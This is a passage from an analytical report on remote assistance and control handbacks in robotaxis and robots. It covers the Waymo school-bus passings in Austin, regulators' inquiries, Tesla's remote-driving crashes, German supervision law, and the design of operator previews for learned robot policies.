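If a was 50%, meaning the software could not tell either way, the "No" would lower the chance to 2%. If a was 95%, the chance would still be 28%, which is far too high to drive past a school bus. These figures are invented, and NTSB has not published the software's estimate or the agents' error rate. The formula also assumes that agents and the software make mistakes for different reasons. If both rely on the same unclear camera view, they will tend to be wrong together, and the agent's answer is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

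### What investigators have not explained

NTSB has not said what the agent was looking at. Waymo said in a May 2024 blog post, quoted in a document on the Oregon Legislature's website, that its agents can view live feeds from the vehicle's exterior cameras. That general description doesn't establish which views this agent had open, how sharp they were, or whether a passing car blocked the bus at the time. A still image would have been a particularly poor basis for the answer, because the strobing lights could have been off when it was taken. But the stop arms do not flash and should have been visible in any clear view of that side of the bus.

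NTSB gives no clock times for the question, the answer or the car's departure, so the age of the image the agent saw is also unknown. If the image was from before the bus extended its stop arms, "No" might have been correct for that image but out of date, and the remedy would be a faster connection or an expiry time on the answer. If the feed was current, the agent misjudged what it showed, and the remedy would be a better view, better training or a clearer question.

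It is also not known whether the agent's screen showed what the car would do after a "No". This affects whether the event was a surprise as well as an error. An agent who knew that the car would pass the bus would have expected the movement and been wrong only about the bus. But the car driving off might have startled someone who thought the software was collecting a label or would make further checks before moving.

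The biggest gap is in what is known about the car's own perception. The software had detected enough to stop and send a remote agent a question specifically about a school bus with active signals. It then moved while the stop arms were still out, although Waymo said in the same blog post that its software does not rely solely on an agent's input. The software may have had low confidence about the signals throughout, or it may have had fairly high confidence and given the agent's answer more weight than its own estimate. The NTSB would need the vehicle's internal records to determine which happened.

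NTSB has reported the remote agent's wrong answer but has not determined a probable cause, and its account was still preliminary in September 2026. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) therefore overstates the findings. A final report could attribute part of the cause to the agent, the wording of the prompt, the video or the software's rule for acting on answers. The investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis*.

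### Passings with no known remote involvement

Education Week (2026) reported that by late January the Austin school district had documented 23 occasions on which Waymo cars illegally passed its buses. Most were before the East Oltorf Street incident on 12 January. The published descriptions of the other cases, including the passing of a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January, do not mention a remote agent. Remote assistance may have played a part in some of them, but a question and answer have been published only for the East Oltorf Street case.

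Waymo's explanation for the autumn 2025 incidents involved no human. Its recall filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), says that Waymo's software includes features to keep cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. After the update, the software could wrongly classify a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus, and then drive the car on to get out of the way.

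In these cases, the car also restarted too early, but as far as anyone has reported, the software stopped and restarted by itself, so this was not a handback. In one case, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a letter from the Austin school district (Michigan Public, 2025).

NHTSA had opened its inquiry because of an incident in Atlanta, not Austin. According to NHTSA, a Waymo came out of a side street, stopped at a school bus, then drove across the front of it and down its far side. The car passed close to children who were getting off. Education Week reported that Atlanta schools had recorded nine cases of Waymo cars passing school buses since May 2025. If the first happened in May, it came three months before the software release that Waymo blames, so the release cannot have caused them all.

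### The fix and the incidents that followed

Waymo installed a software fix before it filed the recall. The January incident came eight weeks after the company said it had updated every affected car.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys the faulty release |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its inquiry |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
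| 20 November 2025 | The Austin district reports 19 passings |
| 3 December 2025 | NHTSA sends Waymo detailed questions |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes the bus on East Oltorf Street |
| 23 January 2026 | NTSB opens its investigation |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a second inquiry, into whether the fix worked |

Waymo said in its filing that the fixed software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. This rule works only if the software has correctly recognised the bus and its signals. If the car on East Oltorf Street accepted the agent's "No", the rule would no longer have applied, and the fix would not have kept the car still. This is an inference from the filing, since Waymo has not published the rule.

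The filing does not mention remote assistance. Waymo wrote that the update also contained other "enhancements to behavior around school buses" but did not describe them, so it is unclear whether the prompt about active signals was one of these or was already in use.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent about six weeks before the January incident, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. For each incident, it requested the time when the software called for help, any video of an agent's involvement, and an explanation of the software's decision. It also asked how Waymo designs and changes the remote assistance interface. Similar records for 12 January would resolve most of what is still unknown about that morning.

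Whether the fix worked is still disputed. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that, before Waymo filed the recall, the Austin district had complained that five of its 19 incidents came after a 5 November letter in which the company reassured it about software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the finished fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may have been running the old software. The January incidents are harder to attribute to old software.

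In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports from the agency's filing that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

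That majority may make the fix look less effective than it was. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, whereas NHTSA counted later incidents over almost a year, while school districts and regulators were watching closely. The later count could therefore be larger even if the passings became less frequent. But the fix clearly did not end them, and NHTSA has not published how many of the later ones began with a wrong remote answer. If remote agents caused a large share, changing the driving software alone would not solve the problem.

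### Waymo's defence and its critics

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News in January 2026 that its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week. He said that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident the cars did better around school buses than human drivers. In November Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), but Bot Mutiny could not verify this. Even if true, it would not show that the cars had passed no school buses illegally, because a citation requires somebody to record the passing and issue a ticket.

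The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop running near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped running at those times or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, criticised that refusal. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he pointed out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to route the cars away from school buses. He counted two failed fixes and asked how anyone outside a company could trust the next announcement that a problem was solved. He roughly estimated that Waymo's record of school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse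 than human drivers', which contradicts Peña's claim.

Neither side has published enough to settle this. Peña mentioned that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year, but there are far more human drivers than Waymos. A fair comparison needs the number of times each group encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle, but the public summaries don't include it. The Austin count is also unusually complete, because the district's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Koopman noted that the Atlanta reports depended on somebody witnessing the violation.

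Waymo's reported safety record with pedestrians doesn't rebut the criticism either. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. A fleet could have that record and still be worse than people at stopping for school buses, because those stops are a small part of all driving.

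Waymo has since started working with the district to test how its cars perceive the buses' lighting patterns and stop arms, School Bus Fleet reported. These tests could help the software recognize the signals better, so that it needs remote help less often.

### The recalls of November 2026

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, one over cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The reports of the recalls, including The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), do not attribute either problem to remote assistance.

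The traffic-control recall followed a collision in which a car made a similar mistake about when to move. According to a description of the filing on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), officers were directing traffic at a junction on 8 May 2026 when one signalled a Waymo to stop. The car stopped, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from its view. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into the path of a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November.

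On East Oltorf Street, the car started moving after a remote agent told it that the school bus's signals were not active. At the junction, the car started moving without being told it could go, after it stopped detecting the officer who had told it to stop.

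## How robotaxis check human guidance before acting on it

Three weeks after the Waymo car in Austin acted on a wrong answer, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how remote workers guide their driverless vehicles. He wrote to Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which work on driverless cars. All seven had replied by 26 March 2026. Six said that their remote workers advise the vehicle but do not drive it, while Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, draws on these replies and on answers to his staff's follow-up questions.

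### What the remote worker sends

Sometimes the worker only answers a question. According to Waymo's letter, these questions include whether a car is occupied or clean. The Austin prompt about the school bus was also a question.

At Motional, the vehicle's software usually proposes the movement. When a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, for example, it stops and sends the remote agent a description of the situation and a plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area. May Mobility's agents also approve or suggest driving choices when the vehicle would have to go beyond its pre-approved behaviour.

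An agent who approves a plan knows what the car is about to do, while an agent who answers a factual question may not. However, the software computes the plan before the agent sees it, so if the scene changes while the car waits for approval, the agent may approve an outdated plan.

A worker can also suggest a path that the software did not propose, as Waymo and Zoox agents do to help a car get round an obstacle. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives an example from Santa Monica, California. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl, who reported minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and later sent the car directions to move to the kerb.

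In all these cases, the vehicle's software does the steering and braking. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares Aurora's remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. The staff might send a lorry a suggestion about an unusual road closure, which its software follows only if it can find a safe way to do so.

### The check at the moment of execution

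A vehicle can check advice when it arrives, but the scene may change again before the vehicle moves. Motional's software therefore assesses the surroundings when the car carries out the advice. If an object is in the planned path, the car does not proceed, whatever the agent suggested.

None of the companies gave Markey the exact rules its software uses. Taken together, their replies suggest roughly this sequence:

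1. The software confirms that the message came from an authorised worker and has not expired.
2. It compares the suggested movement with what the sensors detect now, including where moving road users are heading.
3. It carries out the suggestion, adjusts it, delays it or rejects it.
4. It keeps checking while the vehicle moves.

The evidence for the first step comes mainly from May Mobility's reply, which mentions controls against expired commands. The company described them in its answer about cybersecurity, so their main purpose may be to stop an attacker from copying a command and resending it later. It did not say how long a command stays valid.

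Waymo's letter describes a video from 2024 that illustrates the second and third steps. A remote agent suggested a route, but the car waited because its software had detected a cyclist who would soon be on that route. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space. The agent then suggested that it rejoin the road, and it did.

The cyclist was not yet in the suggested path, so a check for objects already there would have let the car proceed. The software also had to predict where the cyclist was heading. The video shows that Waymo's software can do this, but Waymo chose the example, and one success doesn't show how often the check works.

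The software also has to handle answers it no longer needs. Waymo told Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Suppose a car sends a request to check whether a lorry is blocking its lane, and the lorry drives off before the agent replies "yes". The software needs to match the reply to the original request and discard the reply. Otherwise, the car might start a detour round a lorry that has already left.

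### What the check can miss

A remote worker's advice is useful only if it changes what the vehicle would otherwise do. If May Mobility's software rejected every movement outside its pre-approved behaviour, the company's remote agents would have nothing to approve. Engineers therefore have to decide which of the software's usual limits a person can lift. The companies say that the limits on collisions stay in force. It is less clear whether a person can override the software's other reasons for keeping the vehicle stopped, such as an assessment that a school bus is loading.

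This makes some errors much easier to catch than others:

| Error in the guidance | What could reveal it | Would a check for a clear path catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The suggested path will cross a cyclist's | The vehicle's sensors and its predictions | Yes, if the software detects the cyclist and predicts correctly |
| The path runs into a thin chain or a hidden tree stump | The vehicle's sensors, less reliably | Sometimes |
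| The scene has changed since the worker looked | A fresh view of the scene | Only if the change affects the path |
| The path leads to a dead end | A map | No, but the car can stop safely |
| The worker says that a school bus's signals are off when they are on | An independent reading of the signals | No, if the lane is clear |

Robotaxis can fail to detect even physical obstacles. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes two Tesla robotaxis that hit metal chains across car park entrances, one in Austin in September 2025 and one in Dallas in May 2026. Tesla attributed neither crash to a remote operator in its reports. If the software can miss a chain on a path it chose, it could also miss one on a path that a remote worker suggests.

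A wrong answer about a legal signal is even harder to catch, because the path may be completely clear. In Austin, a check for obstacles would probably have let the Waymo through. To catch the error, the software would have needed to compare the agent's answer with its own reading of the signals, which may not have been good enough to show which was right.

### How old the guidance is

Guidance describes the scene as the worker last saw it. By the time the vehicle moves, the age of that information is

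age = time for the image to reach the worker + time the worker takes + time for the reply to reach the vehicle + any further wait

Markey's investigation focused on the network delay, or latency, which covers the first and third terms. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. The other figures come from the companies' follow-up answers to Markey's office. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

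The companies disclosed much less about how long workers take to respond. Waymo said only that its average time from request to response, including the network delay, is "a matter of seconds". The table below assumes that the worker takes five seconds and that the vehicle moves as soon as the reply arrives. Where a company gave one figure for both directions, the table uses it twice.

| Connection | Image to worker | Worker's response (assumed) | Reply to vehicle | Total age | Share due to the network |
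|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres (median) | 0.15 s | 5 s | 0.15 s | 5.30 s | 6% |
| Waymo, Philippines (median) | 0.25 s | 5 s | 0.25 s | 5.50 s | 9% |
| Motional | 0.30 s | 5 s | 0.08 s | 5.38 s | 7% |
| Nuro | 0.20 s | 5 s | 0.20 s | 5.40 s | 7% |
| Zoox (worst case) | 0.33 s | 5 s | 0.33 s | 5.67 s | 12% |
| May Mobility (worst case) | 0.50 s | 5 s | 0.50 s | 6.00 s | 17% |

The worker's response time accounts for most of the age in every row. Even in May Mobility's worst case, the network delay would be as long as the human delay only if the worker answered within a second. A cyclist riding at 5 metres a second covers about 26 metres in the 5.3 seconds of the first row, and the network delay accounts for only 1.5 of those metres.

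The calculation shows that moving a request from a Philippine centre to a US one would save only 0.2 seconds out of 5.5. This weakens one criticism of Waymo by Markey's office, which objected to the Philippine centres partly because their latency is two-thirds higher than that of the US centres. The longer connection to the Philippines also cannot explain the wrong answer in Austin, because the agent who gave it was in Michigan, according to NTSB. The calculation does not address the office's objection that Waymo's Philippine agents need only a local driving licence.

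The information behind an answer may be less than five seconds old if the worker watches live video right up to answering, because it is then only as old as the last thing the worker noticed. But if the worker looks at the road for two seconds and then spends three seconds drawing a path on the screen, the path reflects a scene that was already three seconds old when the worker pressed "send".

How much a delay matters depends on the question. A road closure will probably still be there a minute later, but a school bus can switch on its lights and extend its stop arms within seconds. A company could set a short expiry time for answers about signals and a longer one for answers about roadworks. It could also ask its agents to answer faster, but they may make more mistakes if they hurry. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, but did not tell Markey how it weighs the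 two.

### Whether the software rejects bad advice

All seven companies claimed their software would ignore dangerous advice, according to Markey's office, although some made the claim more strongly than others. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the worker had seen out-of-date video. Nuro said it designs its software to override risky suggestions. Waymo was more cautious in one passage, saying its software can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate", but the company also said it tests whether the car refuses unsafe paths in every software release.

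Markey's report cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt these assurances. The incident clearly contradicts the claim that a robotaxi rejects any advice that conflicts with reality, since the bus's stop arms were out and the car acted on an answer that implied they were not. But Zoox made the broadest version of that claim, and the car was a Waymo. The incident is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the software will not drive into something, because the car passed the bus without a collision. Both sides could therefore be right about different cases. The narrower assurance is still not enough for children crossing to a school bus, because the law requires drivers to stop before a child is in the road.

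The companies also argued that a vehicle can stay safe without advice. If nobody answers an Aurora lorry, for instance, it can pull off the motorway by itself. Markey's staff replied that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without the help it has just asked for. The objection has some force for a car stuck in a live lane, but less for one that has already stopped somewhere safe and needs guidance to continue.

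Waymo's strongest outside evidence is a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. The auditors visited a remote assistance centre, examined training and daily operations, and confirmed that Waymo followed the AVSC's industry guidance. As Waymo described it, the audit did not measure how often agents give wrong answers or how often the cars act on them.

Measuring that would require knowing at least how often workers give guidance, how often the guidance is wrong, and how often the software rejects wrong guidance. No company told Markey even the first of these. Waymo called its figures confidential and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software's performance, because the software resolves most of them alone. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but not to counting the answers that changed what a car did, which Markey also asked for.

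Waymo's published staffing figures are little help in estimating how many requests its agents handle. About 70 agents are on duty at any time. If they handled ten-second requests nonstop, they could answer about 4.2 million a week, or roughly one for every mile the fleet drives. The real number must be lower, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This suggests that its software has improved at getting round such obstacles, but the number of interactions can't be worked out from these percentages.

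Motional also said that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near-miss involving its vehicles. May Mobility and Zoox referred to the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Those reports would not reveal an error like the one in Austin, where there was no crash.

### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla's remote staff can give advice, change a car's destination and move it a short way forwards or backwards. They can also take direct control in rare cases, when everything else has failed. Tesla told Markey that direct control lets the company move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it.

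According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only if the car's software grants access, and the system checks the quality of the connection and the health of the car before it accepts any commands. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere, Tesla says that direct control can begin only when the car is stationary. The two statements are compatible if Tesla treats anything up to 2 mph as stationary, but the company didn't say whether it does.

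Tesla gave no conditions for returning control to the software. It did not say whether the car must be stationary, who or what ends the remote session, or whether the software rechecks the car's position and surroundings before driving off. Rechecking matters because the operator may have left the car somewhere the software would never have driven. Tesla may well have such checks, since it withheld some procedures as trade secrets.

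Network delay also matters more in remote driving, because the operator must react continuously to the video. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph but about 27 centimetres at 2 mph, so a low speed limit removes much of the risk.

Tesla has reported five crashes during remote driving. Electrek described the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relays Electrek's later account of the other two.

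| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | About 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | About 1 mph |

The first two became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions. Both cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

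A person was controlling the car in each of these crashes, so they were not handback failures. The Houston case is slightly less clear, because the software may have driven onto the grass on the operator's advice before the operator took direct control. Tesla recorded the driver as remote, but wrote that the car entered a grassy slope while its automated driving system "was being supported remotely", and that the operator then hit the stump while continuing to recover the car.

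Tesla's crash reports leave out remote interventions that went well, so Electrek's observation that every intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how risky interventions are. Remote driving accounts for five of Tesla's 36 robotaxi incident reports, although Tesla says it uses remote driving only rarely. This suggests a higher risk per mile than ordinary robotaxi driving. However, remote operators mostly drive when a car is already stuck in an awkward place, and without the number of interventions, nobody can tell how much of the risk comes from these situations rather than from the operators' driving.

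A handback failure would be hard to find in the same data. If a Tesla's software resumed driving after a remote session and the car hit something a few seconds later, the report might list the crash as an ordinary one under automated driving. Readers would learn about the remote session only if the written description mentioned it.

Waymo has a more limited tool, meant for moving a car that has stopped partly in the lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with its wheels at fixed angles, until it is on the hard shoulder. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

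### What the law requires

In a 2026 report, Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. However, Zoox told Markey that NHTSA had given it an exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets requirements for training and reporting. Zoox also follows California's training rules for remote staff. It did not describe any requirement in the exemption or the California rules for a check before the vehicle resumes.

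Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), covers vehicles that drive themselves within approved areas. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), but the vehicle must be able to alert them when it needs a decision.

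Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the only way past is across a solid white line. Under section 1e, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The vehicle stops in the safest place it can and switches on its hazard lights, because it cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line, and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it.
3. The supervisor assesses the manoeuvre and must approve it if the data are good enough and it would not endanger road safety.
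4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

In other situations that the vehicle cannot handle alone, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre instead. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger people, refuse it and bring itself to a safe stop. *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, a German government guide to the legislation, adds that only the vehicle's own functions steer it. Direct control like Tesla's would therefore not fit these provisions.

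The vehicle has to refuse dangerous manoeuvres but not all illegal ones. Refusing every illegal manoeuvre would defeat the purpose of the rule, since the vehicle could never cross the white line to get round the tree. But allowing some illegal manoeuvres gives the German check the same weakness as the American ones. If the software wrongly classified a school bus as not loading, it might detect no danger in driving past.

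The German procedure could still have made the Austin error less likely. Under that procedure, the supervisor has to judge a proposed manoeuvre, so the request would have been closer to "may the car drive past this bus?" than to the factual question the agent received.

Section 1e sets no maximum age for an approval. But section 1g requires the vehicle's owner to record how many manoeuvres the supervisor approved and when, along with the network delay and any commands sent from outside. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these records when it needs them to monitor safety. It could then count approvals, which Markey could not do for any of the seven American companies, and look for crashes soon after an approval.

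## Showing the operator what the robot will do next

A preview shows an operator the robot's next movement before it starts, for example when a remote agent approves a robotaxi's manoeuvre or a technician confirms that a factory arm may return to its path. The software might animate a model of the robot, draw the gripper's route or describe the next step in words, and the operator can stop the robot before it acts. At a handback, a preview could show the operator how the robot will move once she lets go, so that she doesn't have to guess.

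### Approving plans at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

Several teams used previews in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. In the June 2015 finals, robots had an hour to attempt eight tasks based on disaster response, such as driving a vehicle, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. The operators worked from a separate control room, and the organisers restricted the data connection for part of the course.

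Marion, Fallon and colleagues, in *Director*, describe the interface that MIT's team used to operate Atlas, a humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics. Its main window shows a three-dimensional scene made from laser scans, with a model of the robot in its current pose. When the software plans an arm movement, a second robot model acts it out in the same scene. For walking, the window shows the planned footsteps, which the operator can adjust. To pick up a drill, the sequence is roughly as follows:

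1. The software finds the drill in the laser scan and puts a virtual drill in the scene.
2. The operator approves the virtual drill's position or corrects it.
3. The software plans how to reach the drill and shows the movement.
4. The operator accepts or rejects the plan.
5. The software sends the accepted plan to the robot and waits for the movement to finish.
6. The gripper closes.

If the operator rejects a plan, the sequence pauses. She can then control the robot manually, for example by setting a new position for its hand, and return to the automatic sequence after any completed movement. The software restarts the interrupted step unless she selects another one, so she has to find the step that fits the current state of the task, as PLANEX did with its table.

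Checking the drill's position separately from the planned movement is useful at a handback, because the operator may have just moved the drill. A plan to reach its old position could still look sensible on the screen. Step 2 lets her correct the scene before the software plans anything.

### A controller left on after driving

On the first day of the finals, MIT's robot fell while switching from human to automatic control. Two operators had controlled the robot as it drove the vehicle. One turned the robot's wrist with a video-game steering wheel, and the other used a slider to set the angle of the ankle that pressed the accelerator.

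The team then switched to the automatic sequence for getting out of the vehicle, in which the operator only had to approve the software's plans. Marion and colleagues explain that a bug had left out a step between the two tasks, so the ankle's throttle controller stayed on. The ankle was therefore in the wrong position when the robot moved its foot from the pedal to the floor. The operators noticed and tried to correct it manually, but the robot lost its balance as it stood up and fell out of the vehicle.

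According to MIT, the fall broke the robot's right arm, and the team took a 10-minute penalty to reset the robot. Opening the door took 228 seconds longer than the next day, because the operators had to do much of it manually with a damaged robot. They also had to skip the drill task, which needed both hands.

This handback failed in the same general way as the one at Nagoya. A setting from the period of human control was still active when the automation resumed, and it was wrong for the next task. MIT's team had practised both tasks many times but had no room in its laboratory to practise one straight after the other, so it had never tested the transition. Before the second day, the team added the missing step to the sequence, and the robot got out of the vehicle as planned.

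The preview probably could not have revealed this error. The second robot model showed where the foot was supposed to go, but the problem was a controller that should have been off. To warn the operator, the interface would have needed to list the active controllers or check them before the robot moved.

It is hard to tell how common such failures were in the contest. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own reports in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* All the top six teams had major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. But the paper doesn't sort these errors by whether control had just switched between operator and robot. Some other falls had different causes, such as mistakes in measuring the height of the ground.

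A similar-looking incident with Carnegie Mellon University's robot, CHIMP, may not have been a handback failure. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that CHIMP caught a limb on the vehicle while getting out and kept trying until it toppled back in. The operators may not have realised the limb was stuck. Nothing in the report suggests they had left the robot in the wrong mode.

### Two experiments with augmented reality

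A preview helps only if people can read it correctly. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) tested this with a headset that overlays graphics on the wearer's view of the room, showing the proposed motion where the real arm would make it.

The researchers asked 32 participants to decide whether arm motions would hit blocks on a table. Participants were faster and more accurate with the headset than with a two-dimensional display or no preview.

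Depth may explain part of this result. On a flat screen, an arm that will pass 5 centimetres behind a block can look as if it will hit the block, and the viewer has to rotate the scene to find out. In a headset, she can move her head and compare the planned motion with the real block. Rosen and colleagues also point out that people using a separate display have to keep stopping their work to check it.

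Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, studied flying robots, which have no face or body language to show where they are about to go. Participants worked on tasks while a robot moved around near them, and the researchers compared several ways of showing its intentions:

- NavPoints drew the robot's route. A set of seminar slides about the study, Wei's *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, describes it as a series of lines pointing to the target.
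- Arrow also showed where the robot was heading, but in less detail.
- Gaze turned the robot into a giant floating eyeball.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, participants did best with NavPoints and liked it most. With Gaze, one participant could tell fairly well where the robot was going but found the eyeball unnerving. A preview can therefore make a robot predictable without making people comfortable near it.

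Neither experiment tested a handback. Rosen's participants had not just been driving the arm, and Walker's were working near a robot. An operator who has just moved an arm already expects it to do something in particular, so she may glance at the preview and see what she expects. Rosen's participants also knew they were looking for collisions. An operator may miss more than they did, because she has to notice a bad plan among many good ones without knowing what might be wrong with it.

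### What a learned policy can show

Director could show a complete movement because its planner had computed one, whereas a typical learned policy has computed only its next action chunk. If the chunk consists of joint angles, the software can use the arm's dimensions to calculate where each command will put the gripper, and draw those positions as a line. *PATCH* already makes a similar calculation to check for obstacles in the arm's way, so the same information could go to an operator.

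A drawn chunk covers only a few seconds, so it can show the operator that leftover commands are about to swing the arm back, but not which shelf the robot will choose for a mug 20 seconds later.

Two other kinds of preview could cover more of the task. A video-generating model could predict what the cameras will see if the robot carries out its commands. Alternatively, in a system that chooses a written subgoal and passes it to the policy, the software could show that subgoal to the operator first. In the kitchen robot's mug task, each kind of preview would reveal some errors and hide others:

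| Preview | What the operator might see | Error it could reveal | Error it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn path | A line from the gripper to the mug | The arm will hit the open cupboard door | The grip will be too weak to lift the mug |
| Predicted video | The mug moving from the counter to the shelf | The mug will knock over a glass | The mug slips, although the video shows a firm grip |
| Stated subgoal | "Close the cupboard door" | The software has wrongly concluded that the mug is inside | The arm will take a dangerous route to the door |

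Showing a subgoal would be particularly helpful after an operator has done part of the job. In the cup-packing task, a line from the gripper to the lid looks the same whether the box is full or empty. If the display shows "close the lid" while the cup is still on the table, the operator can tell at once that the robot has misjudged its progress.

A subgoal stated in words doesn't determine every movement the robot makes. A policy given the instruction "close the lid" could push the whole box off the table. Showing the subgoal and the planned path together would let operators check both, but they would have more to look at.

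Predicted video looks more complete, but the video model can make mistakes. A model trained mostly on successful recordings may show the robot succeeding when the real attempt would fail. An operator could then approve a bad action because it looked good in the preview. Rosen and colleagues' results are better evidence for a drawn or animated path than for predicted video, because their participants had to judge a proposed motion, not whether a prediction of its outcome was true.

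### Executing the plan that the operator approved

At a minimum, the robot must execute the plan shown in the preview. Director meets this requirement because the software sends the robot the same plan that the operator accepts.

A learned policy can easily break it. Some policies, including the flow policies Black and colleagues used, start from random numbers and refine them into an action chunk. If the software runs the policy twice on the same image, it can get two different chunks. Both may be reasonable, because the people who recorded the training examples may have done the task in different ways.

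Suppose a vase stands between the gripper and the mug. From this position, the policy goes round the left of the vase 70% of the time and round the right 30% of the time. The preview shows the left-hand route, and the operator approves it because her hand is on the right. If the software then discards the previewed chunk of actions and samples a new one from the policy, the arm has a 30% chance of moving towards her hand. Over many approvals, the robot's route would differ from the previewed one 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

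The operator might not notice this problem for a while, because the robot would often do what the preview showed, and she would learn to trust a display that doesn't determine its next movement.

Reusing the same random numbers would help, but the policy would still receive a newer camera image. A small change in the light or the arm's position could change its choice when two routes are almost equally likely. A policy that uses no random numbers can change its output for the same reason. The software therefore has to store the approved chunk and execute it.

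The approved chunk runs out after a few seconds, and asking the operator to approve every new one would be impractical. If a policy starts a new chunk every half second, as in the real-time chunking example, a one-minute task needs 120 chunks. At three seconds per approval, the operator would spend six minutes approving one minute of movement.

A more practical design would ask the operator for approval only at the handback and then compare later chunks with what she approved. For example, if she approved a route to the left of the vase, the software could stop the arm when a new chunk turns right. Real-time chunking could also help if it treated the approved chunk as the previous one, but the approved chunk's influence would soon fade, so the software would still need the comparison.

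### Cancelling an approval when the scene changes

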